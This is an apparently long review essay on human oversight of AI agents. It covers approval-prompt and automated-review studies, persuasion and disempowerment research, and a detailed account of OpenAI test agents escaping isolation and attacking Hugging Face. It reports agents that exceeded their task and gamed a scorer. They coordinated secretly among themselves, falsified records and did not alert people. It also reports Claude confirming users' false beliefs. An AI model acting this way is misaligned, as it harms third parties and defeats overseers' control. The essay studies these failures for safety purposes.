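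The published figures are enough to work out how far the two kinds of reviewer made the same mistakes.

| | Automated review blocked the command | Automated review allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

If the testers and the automated review could each have stopped a command on their own, together they would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the automated review alone. The testers caught about 15% of the commands that the automated review caught but only 5% of those it missed. In the DeepMind fact-checking study, by contrast, people did better than the AI on the cases that were hardest for the AI.

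The automated review did less well in other tests. An earlier version missed 17% of 52 real cases in which agents had gone beyond what users wanted. Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the review had recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. Its main difficulty was therefore the HCI problem of working out what someone had authorized. Anthropic accepts that the system could be worse than manual approval for people who carefully check every action, and it still recommends human review of high-stakes changes.

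The company also compared real sessions that its safety monitoring had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automated review. But an AI model graded the harm, and users weren't randomly assigned to either mode, so other differences between the sessions may explain part of the gap.

Automated review alone doesn't resolve the safety researchers' concern about a hidden goal. If developers train the reviewer in much the same way as the agent, both may have the same blind spots, or in the worst case the same hidden goal. A person still has to check the reviewer, but they can examine a sample of its decisions at their own pace.

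### Tests of remedies

Mitchell and colleagues list many ways to support human overseers, including deliberate friction, review in batches, planted errors, breaks and rotation between tasks, but they don't test any of these methods. Other researchers have tested a few, mostly on people who weren't supervising coding agents.

Interfaces can add friction to make people think before accepting a suggestion. In a 2021 experiment by Zana Buçinca and colleagues, 199 people chose ingredients for healthier meals with help from an AI. Some could see the AI's suggestion only after making their own choice, waiting, or asking for it. They followed wrong suggestions less often than people who immediately saw the suggestion and an explanation. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. A company that chose its interface by user ratings would probably remove the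 friction.

Users could also set rules in advance, when no agent is waiting for an answer. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people who didn't work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email and travel. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond the task, for example by buying a lounge pass or reading private messages. One group decided whether to approve each action. A second group decided only on actions that an automated review had flagged, which included all seven that went beyond the task. The third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action: spending money, sending information, deleting things and accessing private data.

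| Arrangement | Average number of prompts | Excess actions blocked | Excess actions approved when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 18.0 | 59.6% | 40.3% |
| Decide what automated review flags | 10.0 | 53.9% | 46.1% |
| Set rules first | 10.9 | 39.6% | 66.8% |

The people who wrote their own rules got the least protection. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they made most decisions while the agent was waiting, and they usually said yes. Participants explicitly approved 133 of the 148 excess actions that went ahead in this group, yet they felt about as much in control as the other groups. Yan's results don't explain why they approved more often. Some of the actions were fairly benign. For example, all 31 people in this group who were asked about a call to the airport to confirm the flight approved it, and many travelers would consider that good service.

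In the second group, the automated review flagged every excess action, but people still approved nearly half of them. If an automated system only warns people, its success therefore depends on how they respond to the warning.

Approving every action worked best in Yan's experiment, but it involved only 18 prompts. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) uses a model of a reviewer who tires to argue that asking about more actions can make oversight less safe. Suppose four of the 100 actions in a session are dangerous. If the agent asks about all 100, the user might catch each dangerous action 10% of the time, for an average of 0.4 caught per session. If it asks only about the 20 that look riskiest, it might leave out one of the four, but the user might stay alert enough to catch each of the other three 17% of the time, for an average of 0.51. Asking about fewer actions does slightly better, but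 most of the dangerous ones get through either way.

Batch review lets the agent finish a unit of work before showing it to the user, so she can see how the actions fit together. This might have helped with the salary email, if she saw the batch before the agent sent the email. The evidence for batch review is thin. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment in which 48 participants preferred confirming at intermediate points to confirming only at the end, but this preference doesn't show that they caught more errors. Approving a plan in advance has a different weakness. According to research that Mitchell and colleagues cite, experienced developers often assume that an agent will do what its plan describes.

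Anthropic's experiment shows that planted errors can measure attention. An organization could use them to decide when a reviewer needs a break. But each tester received only one planted error, so the experiment can't show whether people become more careful once they expect such errors. Constant planted errors might also become another kind of prompt that reviewers tire of.

Some field research suggests that the reviewer's job itself needs to change. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) gave people 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 test answers. Many tried to check every answer, at about 15 seconds each, and found this ineffective and frustrating. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) followed eight university tutors for three months as they reviewed an AI assistant's conversations with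 students. A filter that let tutors choose which conversations to read made the work more interesting, and they liked sharing cases with one another. But they remained unsure whether their feedback made any difference, which a new interface couldn't fix. With eight tutors and no comparison group, the study is better evidence about how the work feels than about how many errors people catch.

### When the reviewer cannot understand the action

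Adding friction to approvals gives a reviewer time, breaks keep her alert, and reviewing actions in batches helps her connect one step with another. These measures help only if she can recognize a problem when she looks at it properly. Planting errors to test her has a further limit, because people can only plant errors they understand. She could catch every planted error and still miss errors that only a superhuman system would make.

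Often, though, she doesn't need to understand how an action works. The developer in the example might not have been able to decode the deletion command, but she would surely have rejected a prompt that said "This will delete 14 branches from your team's server." *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most approval prompts in commercial products show only a raw command on a single line. Describing the consequences instead would improve these prompts and would remain useful however capable the agent became.

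The description has to come from something more trustworthy than the agent. Yan also built a system in which a language model read software tools' own descriptions and sorted the tools by their consequences, such as spending or deleting. In a simulation, the system failed to stop 14% of the tools that a user's rule should have blocked, and Yan doesn't consider it reliable enough to be a security boundary. Developers can probably do better for deletions and payments, because ordinary software can record which files and accounts an action affects.

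This approach fails when the reviewer can't work out the important consequences of an action. Suppose a superhuman agent proposes a change to the software that controls a power grid. An accurate display could list every altered file and every affected substation, and an expert could study it for a week without knowing whether the change would cause a blackout next winter. She could refuse everything she doesn't understand, but she would lose most of the benefit of using the agent. If she approved the change on trust, her approval would not be a check on the agent. Faas and colleagues write that a gate that people pass as a matter of routine "supplies no oversight at all".

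People could still limit what the agent can do by making it work on a copy of the system, keeping backups it can't reach, and withholding passwords it doesn't need. These limits don't require anyone to understand each action, so they are more promising than any improvement to the prompt. But the agent has to stay within them. In an incident Yan describes, a safety researcher told an agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting messages from her inbox and didn't stop when she told it to. Her limit was only an instruction. A technical barrier is stronger, but it protects people only if the agent can't get around it.

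## The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by agents under test

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing got past the barriers around them and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's researchers had given the agents a batch of tasks and left them to work, some for several days. This is the hardest case for the HCI side, because nobody was conversing with the agents or approving their actions, so there was no conversation to improve or user who could stop them.

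Two detailed accounts appeared on August 26. OpenAI's technical report covers the attack, the warnings before it and the company's response. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the agents' conduct for METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. They spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment. But their agreement with OpenAI excluded the earlier incidents in training, the safeguards and OpenAI's response from the investigation, and OpenAI could redact non-public information. Almost everything known about what OpenAI's staff did therefore comes from OpenAI.

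### From the first messages to the attribution

The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure whether a model can break into a program through one specified flaw. OpenAI switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the most its models could do. About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of an unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model.

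| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May 12 | An agent in training leaves a message asking other agents for a missing file |
| May 26 | Agents reach the internet without permission, and around this time an OpenAI team notices some of the activity |
| June 27 | A security alert leads staff to an ExploitGym run, which they allow to continue |
| July 5 | After an outage, staff discover that agents have taken control of an internal service, and shut it down |
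| July 7 | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests |
| July 8 | Agents set up a new message board and reach the internet again |
| July 11–13 | Agents attack Hugging Face until it cuts off their access |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the breach |
| July 19 | Another alert leads OpenAI to start stopping the ExploitGym runs |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack and informs Hugging Face |
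| July 21 | OpenAI discloses its role publicly |

The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. In less than 13 hours, they went from access to one machine to administrative control across several groups of machines.

### What the agents were after

About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the new board. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands, so most never posted there. About 700 of the agents on the board joined the attack, including over 90% of the 533 that had been there for at least four hours when it began.

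Early reports, including Fortune (2026), said that the agents were looking for the answers to their test. Wijk and colleagues concluded that most of them were trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. The agents had already found a way to produce the correct answer to any task, but they expected the scorer to read their records and reject answers obtained in the wrong way. They attacked Hugging Face to get around that check, but OpenAI had not set it up, so they could have submitted their answers and received full marks without the attack.

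The evidence on motive is good but not conclusive. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found that 97 were interested in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' records. The scorer was the main motive for about 60%, and solutions or records for about 30%. The investigators had no time to check these classifications carefully, and OpenAI's report still describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions. In both accounts, the agents wanted a better score and weren't trying to harm Hugging Face.

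The agents also recognized that they were exceeding their task. One wrote in its reasoning, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another noted that the attack was out of scope, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." At least one agent refused to take part. Wijk and colleagues found between three and six agents that considered alerting people, but none did. Some wrote that reporting wasn't their task or that they had no way to do it, and some posted their concerns on the message board instead.

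Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so they could not read most of the evidence and relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyze it. Copies of the same model had joined the attack. GPT-5.6 Sol made errors and often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was studying. About 7% of the transcripts also contained small falsifications, which the agents had made while looking for ways to fool the scorer. The investigators noticed no deliberate deception by GPT-5.6 Sol but were not confident that they would have caught it. People are already in the situation that scalable oversight was meant for, and they have few independent ways to check their AI assistants.

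### The people who set the tasks

Some of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 had never been solved by any model. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. OpenAI also gave some agents far more time to reason than its products allow, and the agents that reasoned longer were more likely to join the board.

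The instructions clearly told each agent to use only the specified flaw and warned that it would fail if it used any other method. The agents discussed this rule at length while trying to get around it. In Terry and colleagues' terms, the agent and user did not agree on the method, but the agent knew what the user wanted. This supports the safety researchers' view that a system can understand people well and still do something else.

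A later experiment complicates that conclusion. OpenAI repeated the test with the instructions and surrounding software of its commercial coding product, which tell the model to stay within bounds and avoid harm. The models' tendency to break into systems outside the task fell to less than 1% of its previous level. So reminding an agent of what it already knows can help. OpenAI calls the result preliminary. Because the instructions and the software changed together, it is unclear which made the difference. Even a reduction of this size would leave about seven of the 700 attackers, and a single agent that posts a discovery can help many others.

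An HCI researcher could reasonably blame the test's design as well, because it gave agents with impossible tasks no good way to finish them. Developers could let agents declare a task impossible without losing marks, and give them a channel for reporting other agents to a person. They could then run the same tasks with and without these options and count how many agents misbehaved. The reporting channel alone might achieve little, since the agents that complained of having no way to report didn't look for one.

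Training had also encouraged this behavior. In one training task, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but the interface had no way to set it. The agent took more control of the machine than it was supposed to have, changed the time and received a reward. OpenAI found that such behavior became more common during one of the training runs behind the research model. Here the reward itself favored the wrong behavior, so inner misalignment isn't needed to explain it. Inner misalignment may help explain why some agents risked ending their own runs to send others information about the scorer, although they had nothing to gain. OpenAI suspects that the agents' unauthorized cooperation grew out of training in which working with other agents was useful.

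The reports therefore establish faults in the tasks, in the agents' isolation and in the goals the agents had learned. How much each fault contributed is a matter of interpretation, because nobody has rerun the test changing one factor at a time.

### The people who monitored the agents and received warnings

OpenAI already had software that searches models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but had mainly used it to monitor employees' use of coding agents rather than research runs. The company says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach, though the people who made that estimate now know what to look for. If the estimate is right, the failure was organizational, because OpenAI had a suitable method and hadn't applied it where the risk was greatest.

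Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warnings. Around May 26, a team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. OpenAI's report doesn't explain how the team responded. On June 27, on-call staff traced an alert to ExploitGym and learned that its agents were using a message board, but advised that there was no need to stop the run. On July 5, responders shut down the service that the agents had taken over and began repairs. The leaders responsible for incident response still did not understand that the agents had a message board or why it mattered, and the tests resumed two days later.

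In Endsley's terms, the staff perceived the activity and partly understood it but didn't anticipate what would follow. This may have been because attacks are normal in a test of attacking skill, so an alert about suspicious traffic doesn't by itself show whether an agent is attacking its assigned target or the laboratory. That explanation is more likely than approval fatigue, since nobody was working through a queue of requests. If it is right, part of the failure was one of interaction in the broad sense that Hullman defended, because the alert drew attention to the activity but didn't help staff judge whether the run was still within its limits.

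This is an interpretation, and hindsight makes it attractive. OpenAI hasn't said how many similar alerts turned out to be harmless, so it is hard to judge whether the June 27 decision was unreasonable. Researchers could test the interpretation by showing the same evidence, mixed with harmless alerts, to experienced responders at other companies. Half the responders would be allowed to stop a run on suspicion, and the other half would need proof. A large difference between the groups would suggest that decision rights were the problem. If few people in either group stopped the run, the alert itself would need improvement.

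IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) points to gaps in monitoring and governance, while CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports the company's conclusion that alignment failed as much as security did. These readings are compatible, since the agents' training helps explain why they attacked, while nobody stopping them is partly explained by how OpenAI was organized.

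### The people who responded

Hugging Face ended the attack on its systems before OpenAI knew its agents were responsible. On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.

OpenAI discovered its own role through a separate attack. On July 19, an alert went off at 12:03 UTC while agents were breaking into the company's internal systems. Responders began stopping the runs at 17:37. In the meantime, the agents had read 956 of OpenAI's stored passwords, keys and other secrets. The next day, staff found material from Hugging Face among the agents' files, and the two companies realized that they might be investigating the same incident.

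OpenAI has since changed its rules. It now aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after its monitoring flags concerning activity. If they cannot confirm within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI is also working on a system that stops a test when nobody responds to an alert, and is specifying who may order a pause.

This reverses the default from June, when the run continued because nobody had decided to stop it. Staff are now supposed to stop a run unless they can show that it is safe. HCI researchers have long known that defaults affect what people do, and this one makes the decision easier for a tired or uncertain responder. It could still fail if false alarms are so common that staff learn to dismiss them, and OpenAI's report gives no figures on how often they occur.

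### Human factors research and Rasmussen's framework

Human factors research, also called ergonomics, overlaps with HCI but focuses more on organizations and dangerous work. Its researchers began studying artificial general intelligence (AGI) well before this incident. In *Putting the humanity into inhuman systems*, Salmon considered how 15 categories of human factors methods could help design Prometheus, a fictional superintelligent system. In *Managing the risks of Artificial General Intelligence*, Salmon and colleagues (2023) found little evidence that their discipline was influencing how AGI was being developed.

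Other studies tried to forecast what could go wrong. In *When tomorrow comes*, Salmon, Baber and colleagues imagined an uncrewed combat aircraft run by a generally intelligent system. They identified five kinds of risk: poor performance, misaligned goals, superintelligence, excessive control and the weakening of human abilities. *Forecasting emergent risks in advanced AI systems* (2024) did the same for a system that manages road transport, and the risks it identified included removal from human control and self-preservation. Removal from human control fits the July attack, but self-preservation fits poorly, because some agents accepted the end of their own runs to help the others.

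The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen published the framework most relevant to the incident in 1997. He treated safety as a problem of control across several levels: government, regulators and industry bodies, the company, its managers, its staff, and the dangerous work itself. Laws, policies and instructions pass down through the levels, and information about what is happening has to pass up. An accident can occur when this exchange breaks down, even if each person's decision looked reasonable at the time. Pressure to save money and effort also gradually pushes work toward the limit of what is safe.

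*The Moral Compass as a Design Constraint* adapts this framework to artificial general intelligence and describes alignment as a hierarchical control problem. It proposes displays that show operators how close a system is to operating unsafely. It also recommends the practices of high reliability organizations, such as nuclear power stations, which can't rely on trial and error because the first serious mistake may be a disaster. These practices address a weakness of Shneiderman's flight recorder, which helps people learn from a failure only if they survive it.

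### Testing the framework on the incident

Rasmussen's framework explains the missed warnings well. The staff who traced the June alert knew about the message board, but the leaders who could have ordered a wider investigation did not realize it was important. OpenAI's new rules on escalation and decision rights are meant to fix this problem. Economic pressure may also have encouraged the company to resume testing so soon, but neither report establishes that.

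The higher levels played little part in events. Outside investigators came after the attack, by invitation and on terms OpenAI had agreed to. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants outsiders to examine whether particular training runs caused such behavior and whether the planned remedies would work. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* wanted investigators to have the same access and editorial independence as the US National Transportation Safety Board, required by law if necessary.

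Another incident in 2026 shows why the top level matters. In June, AI agents gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and months passed before anyone told the government. By comparison, OpenAI informed Hugging Face on the day it made the connection. Whatever the agents in the Medicare case were trying to do, it was up to people to tell the government, which couldn't respond to an incident it didn't know about.

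Rasmussen's framework fits the lowest level less well. A chemical reaction can escape through a weak valve, but the agents searched for weaknesses and told each other where to look. They also organized themselves. One agent sent about 10% of the assignments on the message board while it was active, and others set up rules for delaying or vetoing an action. When an agent considered emailing a researcher to ask for access to a dataset, it first asked the board for consent. Another agent objected that this would be social engineering, and the first one complied.

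The agents had thus built a second hierarchy with its own controls and no people in it. Some agents had doubts, but they reported them to that hierarchy instead of to OpenAI. Rasmussen's approach could perhaps accommodate this by treating agents as staff as well as hazards. Designers would then have to make sure that agents' concerns reached a person, and that agents had no authority over each other unless a person had approved the arrangement.

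### Whether better organization would contain a more capable system

Safety researchers can accept all these criticisms of OpenAI and reply that a more capable system would exploit whatever gap remained. OpenAI's report supports them, stating that agents may find and abuse a single misconfiguration in an otherwise perfect environment. A simple calculation shows why large numbers make this worse. If each of n agents independently has a probability p of finding a particular gap, then:

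P(at least one finds it) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If each of 700 agents has a one in 1,000 chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 50%. If better models raise each agent's chance to one in 100, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 99.9%. Copies of the same model probably try many of the same things, so the true figures would be lower. But the agents in July shared what they found, so one agent's success was enough for all of them.

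OpenAI's answer is to use several independent barriers, so that the agents would have to defeat all of them, and to have its own models test the barriers continually. Most of this is security engineering, but it still depends on people. OpenAI observes that gaps often come from human error or from unrelated changes that combine over days or weeks. Good communication within an organization will reduce these gaps but not eliminate them.

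OpenAI's staff had time to act, since they first noticed the agents' misconduct about 46 days before the attack on Hugging Face began. A pause in July until somebody understood the message board would probably have prevented the attack. The warnings were also easy to see, because the agents disrupted a service that their own tests relied on. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents often tried to fool automatic checks, but found only rare and weak signs that they meant to hide from people.

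A system that regarded people as the main obstacle might give them no such warning. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the incident was a major warning shot and might be the last. Human factors researchers can help an organization act on a warning, but they can't supply one that a system has suppressed. In a contained exercise with each new model, developers could measure the time between the first detectable misconduct and serious harm, and compare it with the time their staff need to respond. In July, staff had weeks before the attack began, but after the agents ran their first command on a Hugging Face machine, they took less than 13 hours to gain administrative control of the company's systems. If future systems leave staff only hours, or no time at all, the response will have to be automatic, and people will contribute mainly before the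 test starts.

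## Persuasion and dependence among large numbers of users

The attack on Hugging Face was a distinct event that its victim noticed, but some researchers think people could also lose control over AI without such an event. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a gradual loss of control, in which many lesser disruptions weaken society until some critical event triggers a catastrophe that nobody intended and no single AI system caused.

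If this can happen, the ordinary failures that HCI researchers study could contribute to a catastrophe even if no system has a hidden goal. But small harms don't automatically add up to a catastrophe. If a chatbot gives a million people bad advice about a million different quarrels, it causes a lot of unhappiness, but people can still notice the problem and fix the chatbot. To threaten human control, the failures would have to push many people in the same direction for a long time, or damage people's ability to correct mistakes.

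### Disempowerment in conversations with Claude

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for situational disempowerment in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from December 12 to 19, 2025. They call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgments are not really her own, or her actions conflict with her values. If she is deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest, for example, an assistant could disempower her by convincing her that the forest is scrubland, pressuring her into ranking jobs above wildlife, or drafting a public comment that misstates her position.

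Overseers who can no longer recognize a machine's errors would be disempowered in this sense, because they need that skill to see what is happening. Losing a skill is not disempowering by itself. For example, someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS is not disempowered.

Researchers can rarely tell a person's values from a transcript, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger one rated the rest for this potential, from "none" to "severe".

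| What the ratings found | Share of all conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% |
| Severe potential to distort value judgments, or actions | Lower, but above 0.01% for each |
| A severely vulnerable user | About 0.3% |
| Signs that a user had adopted a false belief | 0.048% |
| Signs that a user had acted against her values | 0.018% |

These rates are low, but 0.076% of 100 million conversations a day would be 76,000 conversations. The potential for disempowerment also varied by subject. It was moderate or severe in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with under 1% of those about software.

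In some of the severe cases, Claude told users that their theories about being stalked or spied on were "CONFIRMED". In others, it wrote complete romantic messages and told users when to send them. Some users sent such messages and regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Those who had adopted false beliefs mostly kept believing them.

### What users liked, and what transcripts cannot show

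Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The share of thumbs-up was above average in conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, and in those where the user had apparently adopted a false belief. It was below average when there were signs, often expressions of regret, that a user had acted or made value judgments against her own values. A company that trained a model on these ratings could repeat the mistake behind the GPT-4o update.

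Developers don't have to train on raw ratings, however. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts designed to bring out disempowering answers, then used a reward model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness to choose among up to 32 answers to each. The chosen answers were disempowering about as often as answers picked without the reward model, so using it neither worsened nor reduced the problem.

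Among the rated conversations, the share with moderate or severe potential grew between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025. The sharp rise came shortly after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but Sharma and colleagues don't conclude that the failure grows with capability. One other possible explanation is that as models make fewer basic mistakes, fewer people leave feedback about them, so personal conversations make up more of the sample.

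A study of transcripts also has no comparison group. Someone who asked Claude whether her partner was manipulative might have received the same verdict from a friend. Transcripts can't show what most users did afterward, either. People who regret following advice often don't return to say so, which is why Sharma and colleagues think their figures for actual harm are probably a minimum.

The estimated rates of severe cases could be too high or too low. In a test, more than 95% of the AI's ratings were within one level of a person's rating, but a rater that often called moderate cases severe could also pass. The study's most important limitation is that it examined each conversation separately, so it can't show whether one person's judgment gets worse over a year of use. The argument from accumulated harm depends on evidence of that decline.

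Mitchell and colleagues cite this study, along with research on sycophancy, to argue that interactions people find helpful can weaken the independence and skepticism that oversight requires. This is plausible, but researchers could confirm it only by following the same people over time and testing how well they catch errors.

### Model size, training and prompting

Experiments can separate the effect of a more capable model from changes in who uses it. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults each discussed political issues with one of 19 language models. They rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average. The study measured persuasion as the difference between their final ratings and those of a control group that had no such conversation.

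| Change | Added effect, in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.59 |
| GPT-4o from March 2025 instead of August 2024 | 3.50 |
| A reward model picks the most persuasive reply (open models) | 2.32 |
| The same method with leading commercial models | 0.63 |
| An instruction to argue with facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Information about the participant | 0.43 |

Larger models were more persuasive, but size mattered less than what developers did with a model afterward. The fitted line implies that increasing a model's computing power k times adds

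gain = 1.59 × log₁₀(k) points.

By this formula, a developer would need about 160 times as much computing power to gain the 3.50 points that separated two versions of GPT-4o, which are thought to be the same size. Size had no reliable effect among commercial models, whose developers had trained them in different ways.

A reward model was trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. Using it raised the persuasive effect of a small Llama model from about 6 points to about 9, roughly that of the older GPT-4o. A campaign or fraudster could therefore have a very persuasive system without access to the most capable models.

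The methods that increased persuasion most generally worked by getting the model to make more factual claims, but they also made those claims less accurate. When the newer GPT-4o was instructed to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The reward model lowered the accuracy of the open models by about two points.

When Hackenburg and colleagues gave models of different sizes the same further training, however, the larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. False claims don't seem to have been what persuaded people. When the researchers told a Llama model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The models' errors may be a by-product of making so many claims.

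### AI against expert persuaders

None of this shows whether AI persuades better than people do. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared the two directly in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, and canvassers from a British fundraising firm. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

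| Human persuaders | AI's advantage, in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 8.2 |
| Winners of an online persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 4.1 |

The coaching lasted about eight hours. Debaters could talk to the AI that had beaten them, see how much each of their conversations had changed someone's mind, and read what the AI would have said in their place. Afterward, they made about 50% more claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness rose by only one point, which could be due to chance.

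The AI wrote 294 words per message with almost no delay, while the debaters wrote 54 and took about a minute and a half. When the experimenters held the AI to roughly human length and speed, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared, and it made about 12 factual claims per conversation, down from about 37.

In these experiments, AI was therefore superhuman mainly in how quickly it could produce relevant claims. This requires broad knowledge, but not an exceptional understanding of the listener or a hidden goal. In *Artificial Influence*, Burtell and Woodside (2023) had expected AI to benefit from never getting tired and from choosing among many draft replies. But the human persuaders did not get worse over successive conversations, and in the 2025 experiments, choosing among drafts added little to the persuasiveness of commercial models.

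The comparison slightly favored the AI, because the experimenters disabled copy and paste, and human persuaders couldn't type while waiting for a reply. A real campaigner could paste in a prepared page of facts. The persuaders were also strangers to the people they talked to, and friends or trusted doctors might do better.

Changing the format of the conversation did more than training the AI's human rivals, which is the most useful result for HCI. Limiting the AI's messages reduced its effect by 4.2 points, whereas coaching the rivals raised theirs by one point at most. A designer could impose the same limit on a real product, but someone who sells persuasion would have no reason to want it, and ordinary users might prefer long answers.

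Listeners couldn't protect themselves by spotting false claims. Their sense that a persuader had lied was almost unrelated to the share of that persuader's claims that were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05). These listeners heard only one side, whereas judges in the debate experiments had an opponent to point out each AI's errors.

In another experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking with an AI raised the average donation by 21 pence compared with a control group, while talking with a professional canvasser raised it by 7 pence.

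### The gradual disempowerment argument

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control without any AI persuading or deceiving them. In its account, economies, cultures and states mostly serve people tolerably well, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but more because these systems can't function without people's work and thought. A government that ruined its citizens would lose its tax revenue, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd.

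AI then reduces this dependence. A company that insists on human supervision loses business to one that lets AI decide faster and more cheaply, and governments face similar pressure from rival states. People can become less important without anyone wanting that, because each company or government is trying not to fall behind.

| System | Why it depends on people now | What AI could change |
|---|---|---|
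| Economy | People do the work and spend the wages | Less money goes to workers, so production follows their wishes less |
| Culture | Ideas need people to create and spread them | AI creates and spreads ideas, including some that harm people |
| State | It needs taxpayers, officials, police and soldiers | It taxes AI companies and automates its offices and security forces |

These systems already reward some things that are bad for people. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to pursue such rewards more effectively than people do, which would widen the gap between what the systems produce and what people want.

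They also doubt that one system would keep the others in check. If AI takes over most paid work and the state supports everyone who loses a job, that solves the immediate problem but leaves citizens dependent on a state that no longer needs their taxes. Companies that profit from automation can also spend money on lobbying and advertising to protect it.

At the end of this process, people can't meaningfully command resources or influence what happens. They might still live comfortably in an economy that mostly serves AI systems or, in the worse case, AI companies might outbid them for land and energy until they can't afford necessities. Kulveit and colleagues call either outcome an enormous loss, and they think the process could end in human extinction.

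All of this could happen without any AI scheming, even if each one did exactly what its user asked. This makes the argument awkward for HCI to rely on, because perfect agreement between every user and every assistant would not prevent the outcome. Sharma and colleagues accept that it could happen with or without the distortions they measured.

They do suggest one way the distortions could contribute. Before AI replaces workers, people who work with AI will compete with people who work alone. If the work of people using AI costs less but reflects their values less well, important work could come to reflect what people value less well while people are still doing it. HCI researchers are well equipped to study this, for example by asking people months later whether they still endorse what they wrote or decided with an assistant's help.

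The argument comes from AI safety researchers, so the two sides of the dispute don't clearly disagree about it. Kulveit and colleagues maintain that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions is not enough, a complaint many HCI researchers would recognize. Two of these researchers, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also worked on the study of Claude conversations, whose lead author was at Anthropic. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, supported the experiments with expert persuaders.

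### Objections to the argument

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes the argument and a similar one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, pointing out that both assume uninterrupted progress in AI. The assumption matters because Kulveit and colleagues' argument requires AI to become a better or cheaper choice than people in almost every role, though not through any sudden jump in capability. If progress stopped well short of that, companies and states would still depend on people and would have to take some account of them.

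States might also keep serving people they no longer need. Against this, Kulveit and colleagues cite countries that can ignore their citizens because they live on oil revenue. Norway has a great deal of oil revenue and is still a democracy, but it was a democracy before it found the oil, and it still taxes its citizens. It is therefore evidence only that good institutions can survive when a state depends less on its people. No state has stopped depending on its people entirely, so we have no evidence of what would happen then.

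A critic can also ask why people would let this happen, since a good assistant could warn its user that a proposed law would reduce her influence and help her organize against it. Kulveit and colleagues answer that noticing the loss of influence is not enough to prevent it, because those who hold back from using AI lose out to those who don't. This is a serious problem, but people have sometimes solved similar ones, for example with child labor laws that bind every employer.

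The persuasion experiments make the critic's remedy look less secure. If people's assistants are also the best persuaders, whoever controls those assistants can influence which laws people object to. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that AI developers could gain power by deciding which positions their models will argue for. They add that cheap persuasion could instead help small charities and activists compete with richer rivals.

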